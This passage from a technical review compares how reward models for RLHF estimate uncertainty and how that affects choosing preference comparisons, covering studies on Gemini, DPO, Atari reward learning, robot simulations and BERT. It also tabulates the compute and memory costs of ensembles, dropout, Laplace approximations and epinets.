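Dwaracherla and colleagues tested both rules with their ensemble of ten heads on frozen Gemini Nano embeddings. In each round, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each of 32 prompts, the algorithm chose two per prompt, and a simulated rater labelled them. The rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, agreed with about 75% of held-out human labels. To measure progress, the researchers used the trained reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, then averaged the rater's probability of preferring that response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

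They compared the two rules with passive exploration, which sends the rater two random responses, and with Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single head and no uncertainty estimate. Boltzmann exploration picks each response with a probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the response's score, so at a low temperature T it mostly compares high-scoring responses. It did best among the rules they tried that had no uncertainty estimate.

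Double Thompson sampling learned fastest over five random seeds. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. It also clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, so its advantage did not come only from comparing high-scoring responses. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept choosing comparisons whose information did not help find the best response, as in the comparison of C with D.

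Part of the lead over Boltzmann exploration could come from averaging ten heads rather than from their disagreement. Training the ten heads on passively chosen comparisons would have tested this. Two other results suggest that averaging was not the main cause. The ten heads predicted individual labels about as well as the single head, and making the single head up to 16 times wider brought no substantial improvement.

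### Joint log-loss

The same study also measured the quality of the uncertainty directly. Ordinary log-loss, which reward models minimise in training, scores one label at a time. Joint log-loss scores several labels together:

joint loss = −ln [ (1/K) Σₖ Pₖ(c₁) · Pₖ(c₂) · … · Pₖ(c_τ) ]

where Pₖ(cᵢ) is the probability that head k gives to label cᵢ and τ is the number of labels.

Two ensembles can have the same ordinary log-loss but different joint losses on two independent labels for one pair. In one ensemble, every head gives response A a 50% chance. In the other, half the heads give it 90% and half give it 10%. If the true chance is 90%, the expected joint loss is 1.39 for the ensemble whose heads agree and 1.16 for the one whose heads disagree. If the true chance is 50%, the losses are 1.39 and 1.65. Disagreement therefore lowers the joint loss when the average prediction is wrong and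 raises it when the average is right.

Two random comparisons are usually only weakly related, so a joint prediction about them adds almost nothing to separate predictions. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore used dyadic sampling, which draws two comparisons and then builds a longer list by repeatedly picking one of the two. After 40,000 training labels, the ensemble had a much lower joint loss than the single head but a similar ordinary loss.

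The joint loss result is better evidence about errors than the saving in labels. But a single head is an easy baseline to beat because it has no disagreement, and the study did not measure joint loss for dropout or a Laplace approximation. An average loss can also hide many confident errors.

The researchers also tracked the predictions for one pair, in which the rater preferred the first response 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's average sometimes favoured the wrong response during training, but its interval of two standard deviations always extended above 50%, so the ensemble was uncertain while it was wrong, as it should have been. Its average eventually came to favour the right response, while the Boltzmann model ended up favouring the wrong one. These results are for only one pair.

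### From 200,000 labels to 20,000

Asghari and colleagues used a larger model and also trained the policy as labels arrived. Their nine-billion-parameter reward model takes an epistemic index from 0 to 100. Index 0 selects an ordinary reward head. Each other index selects a fixed random network and a trained one, and the model adds their outputs. The design is therefore an ensemble with random prior functions, not an epinet.

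The study compares four ways of training:

- Offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the initial policy, then trains the reward model and finally the policy.
- Periodic RLHF repeats this process after every 400 batches of 64 labels, using responses from the latest policy.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them at random.
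- Information-directed exploration also works online, but it sends the rater the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference over the 100 ensemble members.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback acted as the rater. It also compared the final policies with the initial one on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000.

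This tenfold saving comes from both online training and uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues say that each brings enormous gains, but they give a figure only for the combination. Online training lets the rater compare responses from an improving policy. It also needed what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number added to each reinforcement signal, to keep the policy's performance from eventually collapsing. Both online methods use the nudge, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of uncertainty.

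Even the comparison between the two online methods doesn't fully isolate the effect of better labels. Online RLHF also trains the policy on the pair the rater compared. Information-directed exploration apparently does the same, so its choice of pairs affects the policy directly as well as through the reward model.

A large saving in labels can also correspond to a small difference in performance. Asghari and colleagues fit each method's win rate after n labels with

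w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are fitted constants. If b were 0.1, ten times as many labels would raise a win rate of 75% only to about 80%. A method that was five points better would then appear to save 90% of the labels. The study's headline claim of a thousandfold saving comes from extending such curves until one million labels match one billion. For offline RLHF, that is 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the experiment.

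Maximum-variance selection succeeds here, despite infomax's poor later results in the earlier study. One possible reason is that the earlier study always drew its candidates from the same unimproved language model. Here, the policy improves during training and writes fewer bad responses, so the rule wastes fewer labels on them.

### Saving labels without finding errors

An algorithm can save labels by avoiding uninformative comparisons. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between them would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

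But the researchers made these selections with the initial reward model, before it had learned from any label. Its heads were still random functions of the embedding, which tend to disagree more about two responses whose embeddings are further apart. The variance therefore measured how different the responses were and could not yet reflect what the model had learned or got wrong. Picking the two most different responses might produce part of the same saving, but the study did not test this.

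A method can also learn quickly while missing its most dangerous errors. Suppose an ensemble misjudges 300 of 1,000 kinds of comparison. Its heads disagree on 200 of them and agree on the wrong answer for the other 100. Selecting uncertain pairs concentrates the labels on the 200, so it may correct them much sooner than random selection would. The learning curve would show that the method needed far fewer labels, even though it flagged none of the 100 confident errors. About a tenth of randomly selected labels would go to those 100 kinds, compared with almost none of the labels selected by uncertainty. Simulated raters, like gold models, also hide any consistent human mistakes.

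Measuring the final policy instead of the reward model adds a step, policy training, between the uncertainty estimates and the result. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes its own way of choosing comparisons, argues that a better reward model may not produce a better policy after reinforcement learning. It also argues that different language models need different preference data, so a reduction in labeling found with one model may not carry over to another.

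### One ensemble, two selection rules

A failure to save labels does not show that the uncertainty estimates are poor either. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used the same Reddit and news summaries as Gleave and Irving. The uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble of MLP heads on a frozen seven-billion-parameter language model. The labels were human judgements, and the algorithm chose 320 pairs at a time from a pool of about 92,000.

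Choosing the pairs with the highest mutual information was no better than random choice on Reddit. The main reason seems to be that the pool contains only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and the algorithm sometimes picked more than ten pairs with the same one. Each of those pairs was uncertain on its own, but a label for one would have reduced the uncertainty about the others. The algorithm didn't take this into account because it calculated the uncertainty only once per batch.

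Melo and colleagues kept the ensemble and added a term for the diversity of the prompts:

score = I + β [ log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d ]

D(x) grows with the distance from prompt x to its nearest neighbours in the pool, so the term is larger for unusual prompts. n(x) is the number of already chosen prompts that lie close to x. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and the researchers set d to 1, so the first choice near x lowers the bracket by 1, the second by another 0.5 and the third by another 0.33. This makes further choices nearby less likely.

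With this rule, the reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random choice on Reddit and 68% fewer on news. With about 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on all 92,858. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters, while choosing by mutual information alone still didn't help. The uncertainty estimate was therefore useful, and the original failure came from the selection rule.

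Results got worse when the researchers removed the uncertainty term, so diversity did not account for the whole gain. Results also got much worse when total uncertainty replaced mutual information, probably because total uncertainty favours pairs on which raters disagree. Both controls use human labels and change only one part of the rule, so they are better evidence than the headline saving that disagreement between heads is useful. However, they measure the average log-likelihood of the test labels and don't show whether uncertainty was highest on the pairs that the reward model got wrong.

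Melo and colleagues suggest that repetition also helps explain Gleave and Irving's null result. It may explain less of that result, because Gleave and Irving chose each pair from 16 random ones, which limits repetition more than taking the 320 most uncertain pairs from the whole pool.

The same uncertainty estimate and selection rule can also appear to succeed or fail depending on the test data. Reward models trained on Reddit comparisons chosen by mutual information alone were more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons when tested on news, but not when tested on Reddit.

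### Dropout in a DPO policy

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, used Monte Carlo dropout to choose prompts for DPO. For each prompt, their method estimates how often a response would beat one from the starting policy, with an upper and a lower bound from dropout. It then computes

α(x) = highest upper bound − highest lower bound

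where each maximum is over the candidate responses to prompt x. If response A has bounds of 40% and 80% and response B has bounds of 55% and 65%, α is 80 − 55 = 25 points. The method drew 96 prompts at a time and trained on the 32 with the largest α.

In experiments by Mehta and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training labels and GPT-4o judged the results. Across several datasets and three policies, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, the chosen prompts generally gave higher win rates than random ones late in training. Mehta and colleagues claim gains of more than 13%, but they describe the results as noisy and ran few seeds. Their method also chose one response in each pair for its high upper bound, so the gain did not come only from choosing uncertain prompts.

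They also checked the uncertainty directly on 20,560 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, comparing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one written by GPT-3.5. The log-probabilities of the wrong answers varied most under dropout. This is encouraging, but a wrong answer is not the same as a wrong prediction. If the model gives the wrong answer a low probability, it has judged that answer correctly. Log-probabilities of unlikely words may also vary more under dropout simply because the words are unlikely. Using the probability alone as a baseline would show whether dropout adds any information. (The printed formula for the standard deviation does not subtract the mean. Taken literally, it would mostly measure how improbable an answer is, but this is probably a misprint.)

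### A Laplace approximation with a mixed rule

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a reward model's last layer. The method draws a reward function from the resulting Gaussian and takes the response it scores highest. It then chooses a second response for comparison using two criteria, mixed by a weight between 0 and 1. One favours strong responses, and the other favours the response whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain.

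The main test did not involve language. The algorithm searched for the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function with a narrow curved valley, using only comparisons between points. In two dimensions, its final error was 44% lower than that of a method based on Gaussian processes. But the two methods used different models of the reward, and the Gaussian process was so slow that it completed only about 850 queries in the ten hours allowed, so the result provides little evidence about which uncertainty estimate was better.

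Varying the weight is more informative because it leaves the Laplace approximation unchanged. An equal mixture needed the fewest comparisons over 38 runs, fewer than choosing the rival by uncertainty alone. Cercola and colleagues also fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter Pythia language model and report better sample efficiency than ordinary RLHF.

### Two uncertainty methods under one rule

To compare uncertainty methods fairly, an experiment should keep the selection rule, candidate pairs and training procedure fixed. Most of these studies instead compare one uncertainty method with random choice, or compare several selection rules that use the same uncertainty method.

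Melo and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of methods on language data. Monte Carlo dropout alone did worse than the ensemble with the diversity term, and adding that term to dropout consistently improved it. The first comparison changes both the uncertainty method and the selection rule, so it can't show that dropout's uncertainty is worse. The second changes only the selection rule. Melo and colleagues don't report how many labels dropout saved once both methods had the diversity term.

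Mehta and colleagues say that dropout and epistemic networks performed comparably well in their initial studies, and that they chose dropout because it needed less memory. They report no measurements from that comparison.

In a robotics study, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used the same mutual-information rule with several uncertainty methods, including full ensembles and dropout, on simulated control tasks. They also tested their own method, which keeps a Gaussian distribution over a small subspace of the network's weights and updates it after each label. It matched or beat the other methods in both label efficiency and calibration. Because the rule stayed the same, differences in the results can be attributed to the uncertainty method more convincingly than in the language studies, though the reward models score simulated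 movements instead of text.

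## The same methods compared in games, simulations and classification

Researchers can hide a video game's score, learn a reward from comparisons and then check the learned reward against the true score. Studies using games, simulated robots and classification tasks have also compared methods, including epinets, that no language reward study has compared.

### A Bayesian last layer against an ensemble and dropout

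Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, introduced Bayesian REX, a last-layer method for learning a reward from ranked recordings of play. For each of five Atari games, they used 12 recordings of mediocre play and all 66 comparisons between them, labelled by game score. A recording's reward is the sum of the rewards of its frames:

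R = Σ wᵀφ(s) = wᵀΦ

Here φ(s) is a frozen 64-number embedding of frame s, w is the vector of final weights, and Φ is the sum of the embeddings. Comparisons between recordings follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Bayesian REX samples from the posterior over w instead of assuming it is Gaussian. At each step, it makes a small random change to the weights and computes how much more or less probable the 66 labels become. If they become more probable, it keeps the change. If they become half as probable, it keeps the change half the time. The weights it passes through over 200,000 steps form the sample.

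The researchers compared this method with an ensemble of five separately trained networks and with dropout, which applied 50 random masks to the last layer. They trained policies on each learned reward and recorded the true scores.

| Game | Best recording | Bayesian last layer | Ensemble of five | Dropout | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,925 | 7,243 | 3,336 |
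| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 254 | 53 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 282 | 112 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 0 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,165 | 388 | 1,033 |

(The Bayesian column is for the average reward over the posterior. The paper's own comparison table seems to swap this column with the one for the single most probable reward, so the figures here follow its main results.)

These scores measure how useful each learned reward was for training, not whether the uncertainty was high where the reward was wrong. They are also noisy. In Seaquest, the policy trained with a single network's reward scored 747, while the one trained with an ensemble of five such networks scored 0, which suggests that a policy's training run can matter more than the uncertainty method.

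Unlike the others, the Bayesian version had an embedding that also learned from extra tasks, such as predicting the next frame. Without those tasks, it still scored about 400 in Breakout, 475 in Enduro and 670 in Seaquest, so the extra tasks don't explain its lead over the ensemble in those games. Its score in Beam Rider fell to about 4,000 without them.

### Recognising a policy that does nothing

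Brown and colleagues tested the uncertainty more directly with a policy that never acts. In some games, this policy survives for almost 100,000 frames without scoring, so a reward function that gives even a small bonus for each frame will greatly overrate it.

Each sampled reward function gives an estimate of a policy's value. The 5th percentile of these estimates is a lower bound, which the true value should exceed with 95% probability. The table compares this bound for the idle policy and for the best of four policies trained on the true score. The idle policy's bound should be lower. Units differ between methods, so the bounds can only be compared within a method.

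| Game | Bayesian: trained | Bayesian: idle | Ensemble: trained | Ensemble: idle | Dropout: trained | Dropout: idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 32 | −1,557 | −304 | −5,644 | 11 | −3,386 |
| Breakout | 6.2 | 1.0 | −2,140 | −95,987 | 29 | 3,912 |
| Enduro | 193 | −32 | 270 | −3,876 | 422 | 850 |
| Seaquest | 25 | 843 | −837 | −28,210 | 214 | 10,479 |
| Space Invaders | 64 | 3.8 | 9 | −312 | 16 | −8.6 |

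The ensemble's lower bound ranked the idle policy below the trained one in all five games, the Bayesian method's in four and dropout's in two. But the ensemble's average reward already ranked the idle policy last in every game, so there was no mistake for its uncertainty to correct. The Bayesian average ranked the idle policy above the trained one in three games, and the lower bound corrected two of those mistakes. Dropout's average made the same mistake in four games, and its lower bound corrected only one.

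The ensemble's bounds also ranked the four trained policies in Breakout in exactly the reverse of their true order. Part of the reason may be how the researchers put the five networks on a common scale. They subtracted each network's average prediction for the weakest policy from all its predictions. The weakest policy's average is then zero for every network, so its estimates vary only because of luck in individual games. The stronger policies' estimates also vary between networks, which lowers their bounds.

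The Bayesian method failed in Seaquest because the reward function had learned little more than that survival is good, which was true of the recordings. Dividing the predicted totals by the number of frames gives an average reward of 0.025 per frame for both the idle policy and the best trained one. A 5th-percentile bound can reveal such a mistake only if at least 5% of the sampled reward functions don't make it. In Beam Rider, enough of them gave idle frames a small negative reward, which added up over 100,000 frames to a bound of −1,557. In Seaquest, nearly all of them gave idle frames a positive reward. Adding one recording of idle play, ranked below the others, moved the bound from 843 to −578.

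A good policy can also get a low bound. One Breakout policy, trained on the most probable reward function, scored 401, over ten times the best recording's score. Its bound was −370, while the idle policy's was 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that the posterior was uncertain because no recording showed a player reaching the top layers of bricks. After they added one ranked recording from each policy, the good policy's bound rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

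### Choosing comparisons for simulated robots

Studies of active learning for language models rarely compare two uncertainty methods under the same selection rule. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) makes this comparison in simulated control tasks, between an ensemble of seven networks and dropout over 30 passes. An algorithm chose pairs of clips from existing recordings, and the labels usually came from the simulator's true reward.

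One selection rule, disagreement, maximises p(1 − p), where p is the share of sampled networks that favour the first clip. It ignores how strongly each network prefers its choice. The other rule maximises mutual information. The researchers then used only the recordings to train a policy on the learned reward.

Many standard tasks can't test a reward model in this way, because the policy does well by imitating the recordings. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, a policy trained with the same reward for every action scored 1,193, while one trained with the true reward scored 1,152. Shin and colleagues therefore focused on five tasks in which uninformative rewards clearly hurt performance. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained with the true reward scores 100.

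| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Dropout, disagreement | Ensemble, mutual information | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 88 | 89 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 53 | 71 | 44 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 84 | 101 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 86 | 92 | 84 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 80 | 105 | 49 | 159 | 65 |

The ensemble beat dropout in all five tasks under both rules. Ensemble disagreement also beat random selection in four of them. (The paper's discussion says all five, but its own results show a loss in the traffic task.)

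The lead over dropout is uncertain, because the two methods produced almost equally accurate reward models under the disagreement rule. After ten rounds of queries, these models ranked held-out pairs correctly 91.2% and 90.9% of the time on average over six tasks, compared with 86.1% for random selection. In the kitchen task, dropout disagreement produced the most accurate reward model, at 99.0%, but the worst policy, so accuracy on pairs evidently didn't measure everything that mattered for training the policy.

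Whether dropout or the ensemble did better also depended on the algorithm that trained the policy. Shin and colleagues report that dropout did better overall with conservative Q-learning, another method for learning from recordings. In the small maze with this algorithm, disagreement scored 102 with dropout and 55 with the ensemble. Each result averages only three runs, so one unusual run can decide a comparison. In the kitchen task, the ensemble led dropout by 159 to 65 under mutual information, but dropout led by 126 to 103 when the average gave less weight to extreme runs.

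In a pilot study with six people, the ensemble led to a better policy than dropout for every participant in the medium maze, under both rules. But choosing pairs at random did slightly better than either method, with an average score of 120, compared with 117 for ensemble disagreement and 135 for the true reward. The researchers suggest that the 100 pairs each participant had labelled were too few for selection to help much.

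### Epinets, ensembles and dropout on text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues compared an epinet with an ensemble and dropout, starting with artificial data. A random network assigned class probabilities to inputs of ten numbers, and each method chose which of 200 training examples to label. The epinet learned fastest, followed by the ensemble and then dropout.

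They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters, on eight text classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. In one task, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At each training step, the algorithm compared 40 examples and trained on the four whose predicted probabilities varied most across draws of the epistemic index.

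With the epinet, BERT needed on average half as many labels to match ordinary training on the full data. Ordinary training was a demanding baseline because the researchers tuned it separately for each amount of training data. The ensemble and dropout also saved many labels, and on the main task they ranked in the same order as on the artificial data.

The saving came mainly from the choice of examples. An epinet trained on randomly chosen examples did much worse, and adding an epinet to ordinary training made no noticeable difference to accuracy. However, an epinet that chose the examples with the least decisive predictions also beat the baseline on the main task, though by less. Osband and colleagues explain that the labels for that task contain little noise, so an indecisive prediction usually means that the model has more to learn. Preference labels are much noisier, so choosing examples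 this way is less likely to work for them.

The study is evidence against reading Gleave and Irving's null result broadly, to mean that ensembles do not provide useful uncertainty for language models. Irving is an author of both papers. Ensembles and dropout can reduce the number of labels needed when well tuned. Tuning mattered, since only one of the five dropout rates tried matched the baseline in all three runs. The study doesn't overturn the original finding about comparisons between summaries.

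### Predicting the amount of evidence

Several recent methods are designed to avoid running many networks. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to a trained classifier. The classifier produces one raw score, or logit, per class, and the added network rescales these logits separately for each input. Another function turns the rescaled logits into positive numbers that define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities.

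With two classes, the numbers 9 and 1 give the first class an average probability of 90% with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The numbers 90 and 10 give the same average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The total, 10 or 100, represents the amount of evidence. Chun and colleagues prove that ordinary classification training doesn't determine this total, because very different totals can fit the labels equally well, so they train a separate network to set it.

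The method consistently outperformed other methods that can be added after training, both on image classification and on questions answered by language models. It needed almost no extra computation to make predictions. The tests measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

In a reward model, the two rewards in a pair could serve as the logits. Both rewards include the same arbitrary constant, which would change the apparent evidence, so the added network would have to learn to correct for it. The added network would also have to extrapolate to unfamiliar responses, as a network that predicts a variance does.

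### Measuring avoidable error with repeated labels

Many of these studies judge uncertainty by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs or reduces the number of labels needed. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared those tests with a measure of regret, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect model would avoid. Regret is usually impossible to calculate because each input has only one label, so the paper used datasets in which many people had labelled each image and treated the share choosing each label as its true probability.

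For a reward model scored by log-loss, regret equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Gleave and Irving calculated with their gold model. Suppose annotators split 60–40 over one preference pair and the reward model predicts 60%. The expected loss is 0.67, but the regret is zero. On another pair, everyone prefers A and the model gives A a probability of only 70%. The expected loss is lower, at 0.36, but all of it is regret. If one pair can be set aside, dropping the first lowers the average loss more, but only dropping the second reduces avoidable error.

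Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for balancing these goals has the form

(1 − λ) × aleatoric part + λ × epistemic part

where λ lies between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, the score ranks cases by total error, and at 1, by regret alone. In the example, the pair to drop changes when λ passes about 0.65. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a different score altogether, the ratio between an input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution and its probability under the familiar one. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's errors at all.

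The researchers tested 14 uncertainty methods and found that the rankings differed greatly between tests, with some methods near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. Rankings within each test were stable across random seeds, so the differences were not just noise. A method that reduces the number of labels needed or detects unfamiliar prompts may therefore be poor at finding a reward model's avoidable errors.

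Their measure of regret also avoids a fault in *RewardUQ*'s ranking score, which mixes uncertainty with accuracy. They set aside increasing shares of the most uncertain cases and average the regret on those that remain. They then rescale this average so that a perfect ordering of each model's errors scores 0 and a random ordering scores 1. Repeated labels on preference pairs would allow the same test for reward models, although the test would not reveal mistakes that people make consistently.

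### Applying these results to language reward models

The game and robot studies resemble reward modelling most closely in their use of comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model. But nearly all their labels follow the true score exactly, so the studies barely test whether a method can tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

In both ensembles, the networks also differ from one another more than most language reward models do, because each started from random weights and developed its own features. They therefore resemble ensembles with separately pretrained backbones more than ensembles fine-tuned from a single language model. The BERT study is a better guide to shared pretraining, because its uncertainty methods build on BERT's final hidden layer. Its success suggests that uncertainty can still be useful with a shared backbone, at least for ordinary text with clear labels.

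Bayesian REX adds up a reward for every frame, so a small mistake grows with the length of the game. This effect carries over only to some reward models. The implicit reward in DPO is a sum over tokens, so it could accumulate errors in a similar way. A reward head gives one number for the whole response, so it can favour long answers but doesn't automatically multiply a mistake by their length.

The largest difference is that training pushes a language model toward responses that the reward model overrates. The BERT study involves no such optimization, and the robot policies could learn only from existing recordings, which limits how far they can exploit a faulty reward. One small test by Brown and colleagues comes closer to the language-model setting. They compared three Beam Rider policies over the same 2,000 frames, so length could not affect the result.

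| Policy | True score | Predicted average | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 2,135 | 36.7 | 19.5 |
| Trained on the Bayesian REX reward | 649 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| Moves back and forth to avoid being shot | 2 | 28.8 | 10.2 |

The Bayesian method correctly ranked the evasive policy last. That policy had learned its evasive behavior from an earlier version of the reward, so its training had not searched for weaknesses in the version under test. The policy trained on the current reward scored less than a third as much as the one trained on the true score, yet its lower bound was almost twice as high.

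## What each method costs to train and run

No method has clearly outperformed the others in comparisons so far, so the choice between them depends heavily on how much compute they need. Some methods multiply the compute needed for training and scoring, while others add less than 0.001% to the compute needed to score a response.

### A worked example

A reward model with seven billion weights, 32 layers and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, roughly the shape of LLaMA 7B, occupies 14 GB at two bytes per weight. The table shows how much more space each method needs for this model, with two bytes for each extra backbone weight and four for every other number.

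| Method | Training | Added numbers | Added memory when scoring | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1 full run | None | None | 1 |
| Full ensemble of 5 | 5 full runs | 28 billion | 56 GB | 5 |
| 20 MLP heads | Heads only, on a frozen backbone | 10.8 million | 43 MB | 1 |
| 8 LoRA adapters | 8 adapter runs | 134 million | 0.5 GB | 8 |
| Dropout before a reward head, 20 masks | 1 full run | None | None | 1 |
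| Dropout in every layer, 20 masks | 1 full run | None | None | 20 |
| Dropout in a DPO policy, 20 masks | 1 full run | 7 billion (reference model) | 14 GB | 2, plus 20 runs of the output layer |
| Last-layer Laplace or confidence width | 1 full run, then 1 pass over the data | 16.8 million | 67 MB | 1 |
| Laplace over LoRA weights | 1 adapter run, then 1 pass over the data | Depends on the approximation | Depends on the approximation | 1 forward and 1 backward |
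| Small epinet | 1 full run, with the epinet | 1.1 million | 4 MB | 1 |

Each MLP head has two layers of 128 units and 541,057 weights. In the epinet row, the learnable part and the prior network are each assumed to be about as large as one such head, though a designer could make them much bigger. A rank-16 LoRA adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights for one square matrix. If it changes four such matrices in every layer, as assumed in the table, each adapter has 16.8 million weights.

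The last-layer methods store a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which is larger than all 20 heads together. Doing the same for one LoRA adapter's 16.8 million weights would require a matrix with 280 trillion entries, or about 1,100 terabytes, so any practical version has to compress it.

### Why the backbone dominates

A backbone uses nearly all its weights for every token, so scoring a prompt and response of 500 tokens takes about 3.5 trillion multiplications. The small heads run once per response, on the final embedding. Twenty heads need 10.8 million multiplications, or 0.0003% of the backbone's total. The last-layer width needs about 16.8 million, or 0.0005%, because the inverse matrix can be computed in advance, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

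Even very large collections of heads add little computation. Asghari and colleagues added 100 fixed random networks with two layers of 256 units and 100 trained ones with two layers of 1,024 to a nine-billion-parameter backbone. They put the increase in parameters at "well under 5%". With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, however, the networks would have about 636 million weights, or 7% of the backbone's total, and the increase would be below 5% only with an embedding of fewer than about 2,600 numbers. Either way, the extra computation for a 500-token input is only about 0.01%.

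Their selection rule would take far more compute if each ensemble member were a full model. For each prompt, it uses 100 ensemble members to compare all 120 pairs among 16 responses. This takes 16 backbone passes when the members share a backbone, but would take 1,600 with full models.

Dropout before the last layer takes just as little compute in a reward model with a linear head, but it takes more in a DPO policy, because the last layer there computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000, about the size of Qwen 3's, each mask requires about 614 million multiplications per response token. Twenty masks require 12.3 billion, more than the backbone's seven billion. The reference model adds another backbone pass.

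### What training requires

Training models one after another multiplies the time but not the peak memory. A common setup for full fine-tuning uses 16 bytes per trained weight, which covers the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. That is 112 GB for seven billion weights, before counting intermediate results. Training a LoRA adapter instead takes 14 GB for the frozen backbone and about 0.3 GB for the adapter's own weights. LoRA reduces computation much less than memory, because gradients must still be computed through the backbone.

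A frozen backbone has to run only once over the training data, because its embeddings can be stored and reused for every set of heads and every setting. The embeddings for the 62,000 pairs in UltraFeedback would take up 2 GB.

Tuning requires many more runs than training the final model. The searches that *RewardUQ* describes add up to 270 runs for the MLP heads and 90 for the Bayesian head across ten backbones. Dropout and the LoRA ensembles were tried on only six backbones. Dropout took 162 runs, and the LoRA ensembles took 54, which trained 432 adapters in total. The dropout and LoRA runs had to train through the backbone, so they couldn't use stored embeddings.

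Stored embeddings also make the last-layer matrix cheap to update. When a new label arrives, one can correct the inverse directly instead of computing it again:

(H + ΔΔᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹ΔΔᵀH⁻¹ / (1 + ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ)

This takes tens of millions of multiplications, but it works only for the unweighted matrix, which *RewardUQ* uses to avoid recomputing the weighted one. With stored embeddings, rebuilding the weighted matrix from 62,000 pairs takes about a trillion multiplications, and inverting it takes roughly 70 billion more. Together, these steps take less computation than scoring one 500-token response. The saving would matter if one rebuilt the matrix after every label, but it would hardly matter if labels arrived in large batches. If the backbone is still being trained, all the embeddings change, so both versions need a new pass over the data.

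### Training once and scoring many times

Whether training or scoring takes more computation depends on how many responses the reward model will score. A training step takes about three times as much computation as a scoring pass, since the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward one. Coste and colleagues trained on 46,000 pairs of responses, so each epoch took about as much computation as 276,000 scoring passes. Their best-of-n experiment used 12.5 million responses, and scoring each of them once takes about 45 times as much computation as one epoch of training. In a search of that size, a method with several backbone passes uses most of its computation on scoring.

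Reinforcement learning can involve far fewer responses. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained each policy with the ensemble reward for 192 steps on batches of 128 responses, or about 24,600 responses per policy. At that scale, training the reward model takes more compute than running it, unless it is used to train many policies.

Zhang and colleagues argue that querying every LoRA member for every response can become a serious bottleneck in reinforcement learning. The slowdown depends on how much of each training step goes to scoring. Scoring often takes less time than generation, because the policy writes a response one token at a time while the reward model can process all the tokens together. If a single scoring pass takes 10% of a step, running eight passes makes the step 70% longer, and if it takes 40%, the step becomes almost four times as long. Running the members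 on separate processors can remove most of the delay, but the total computation stays the same.

The extra memory is harder to avoid. The reward model already shares hardware with the policy, its reference model and usually a network that predicts future rewards. Zhang and colleagues consider full ensembles impractical for large models because all the members have to be in memory during policy training. LoRA adapters solve the memory problem but still require repeated passes.

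### Reported times and hardware

The most detailed figures come from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, which used Gemma-2B and four NVIDIA A40 GPUs. The single reward model took 51 hours to train. Adding nine more linear heads and training all ten on the frozen backbone took another 7 hours.

| | One full model | Ten full models (scaled up) | Ten heads on one backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
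| Size on disk | 9.34 GB | Roughly 90 GB | 9.34 GB |
| Training time | 51 hours | 510 hours | 58 hours |

The 90 GB and 510 hours for ten full models are estimates, because the researchers did not train all ten. They projected the 90 GB, and the 510 hours assumes that each run would take as long as the first. The ten heads have only 20,480 trained weights in total.

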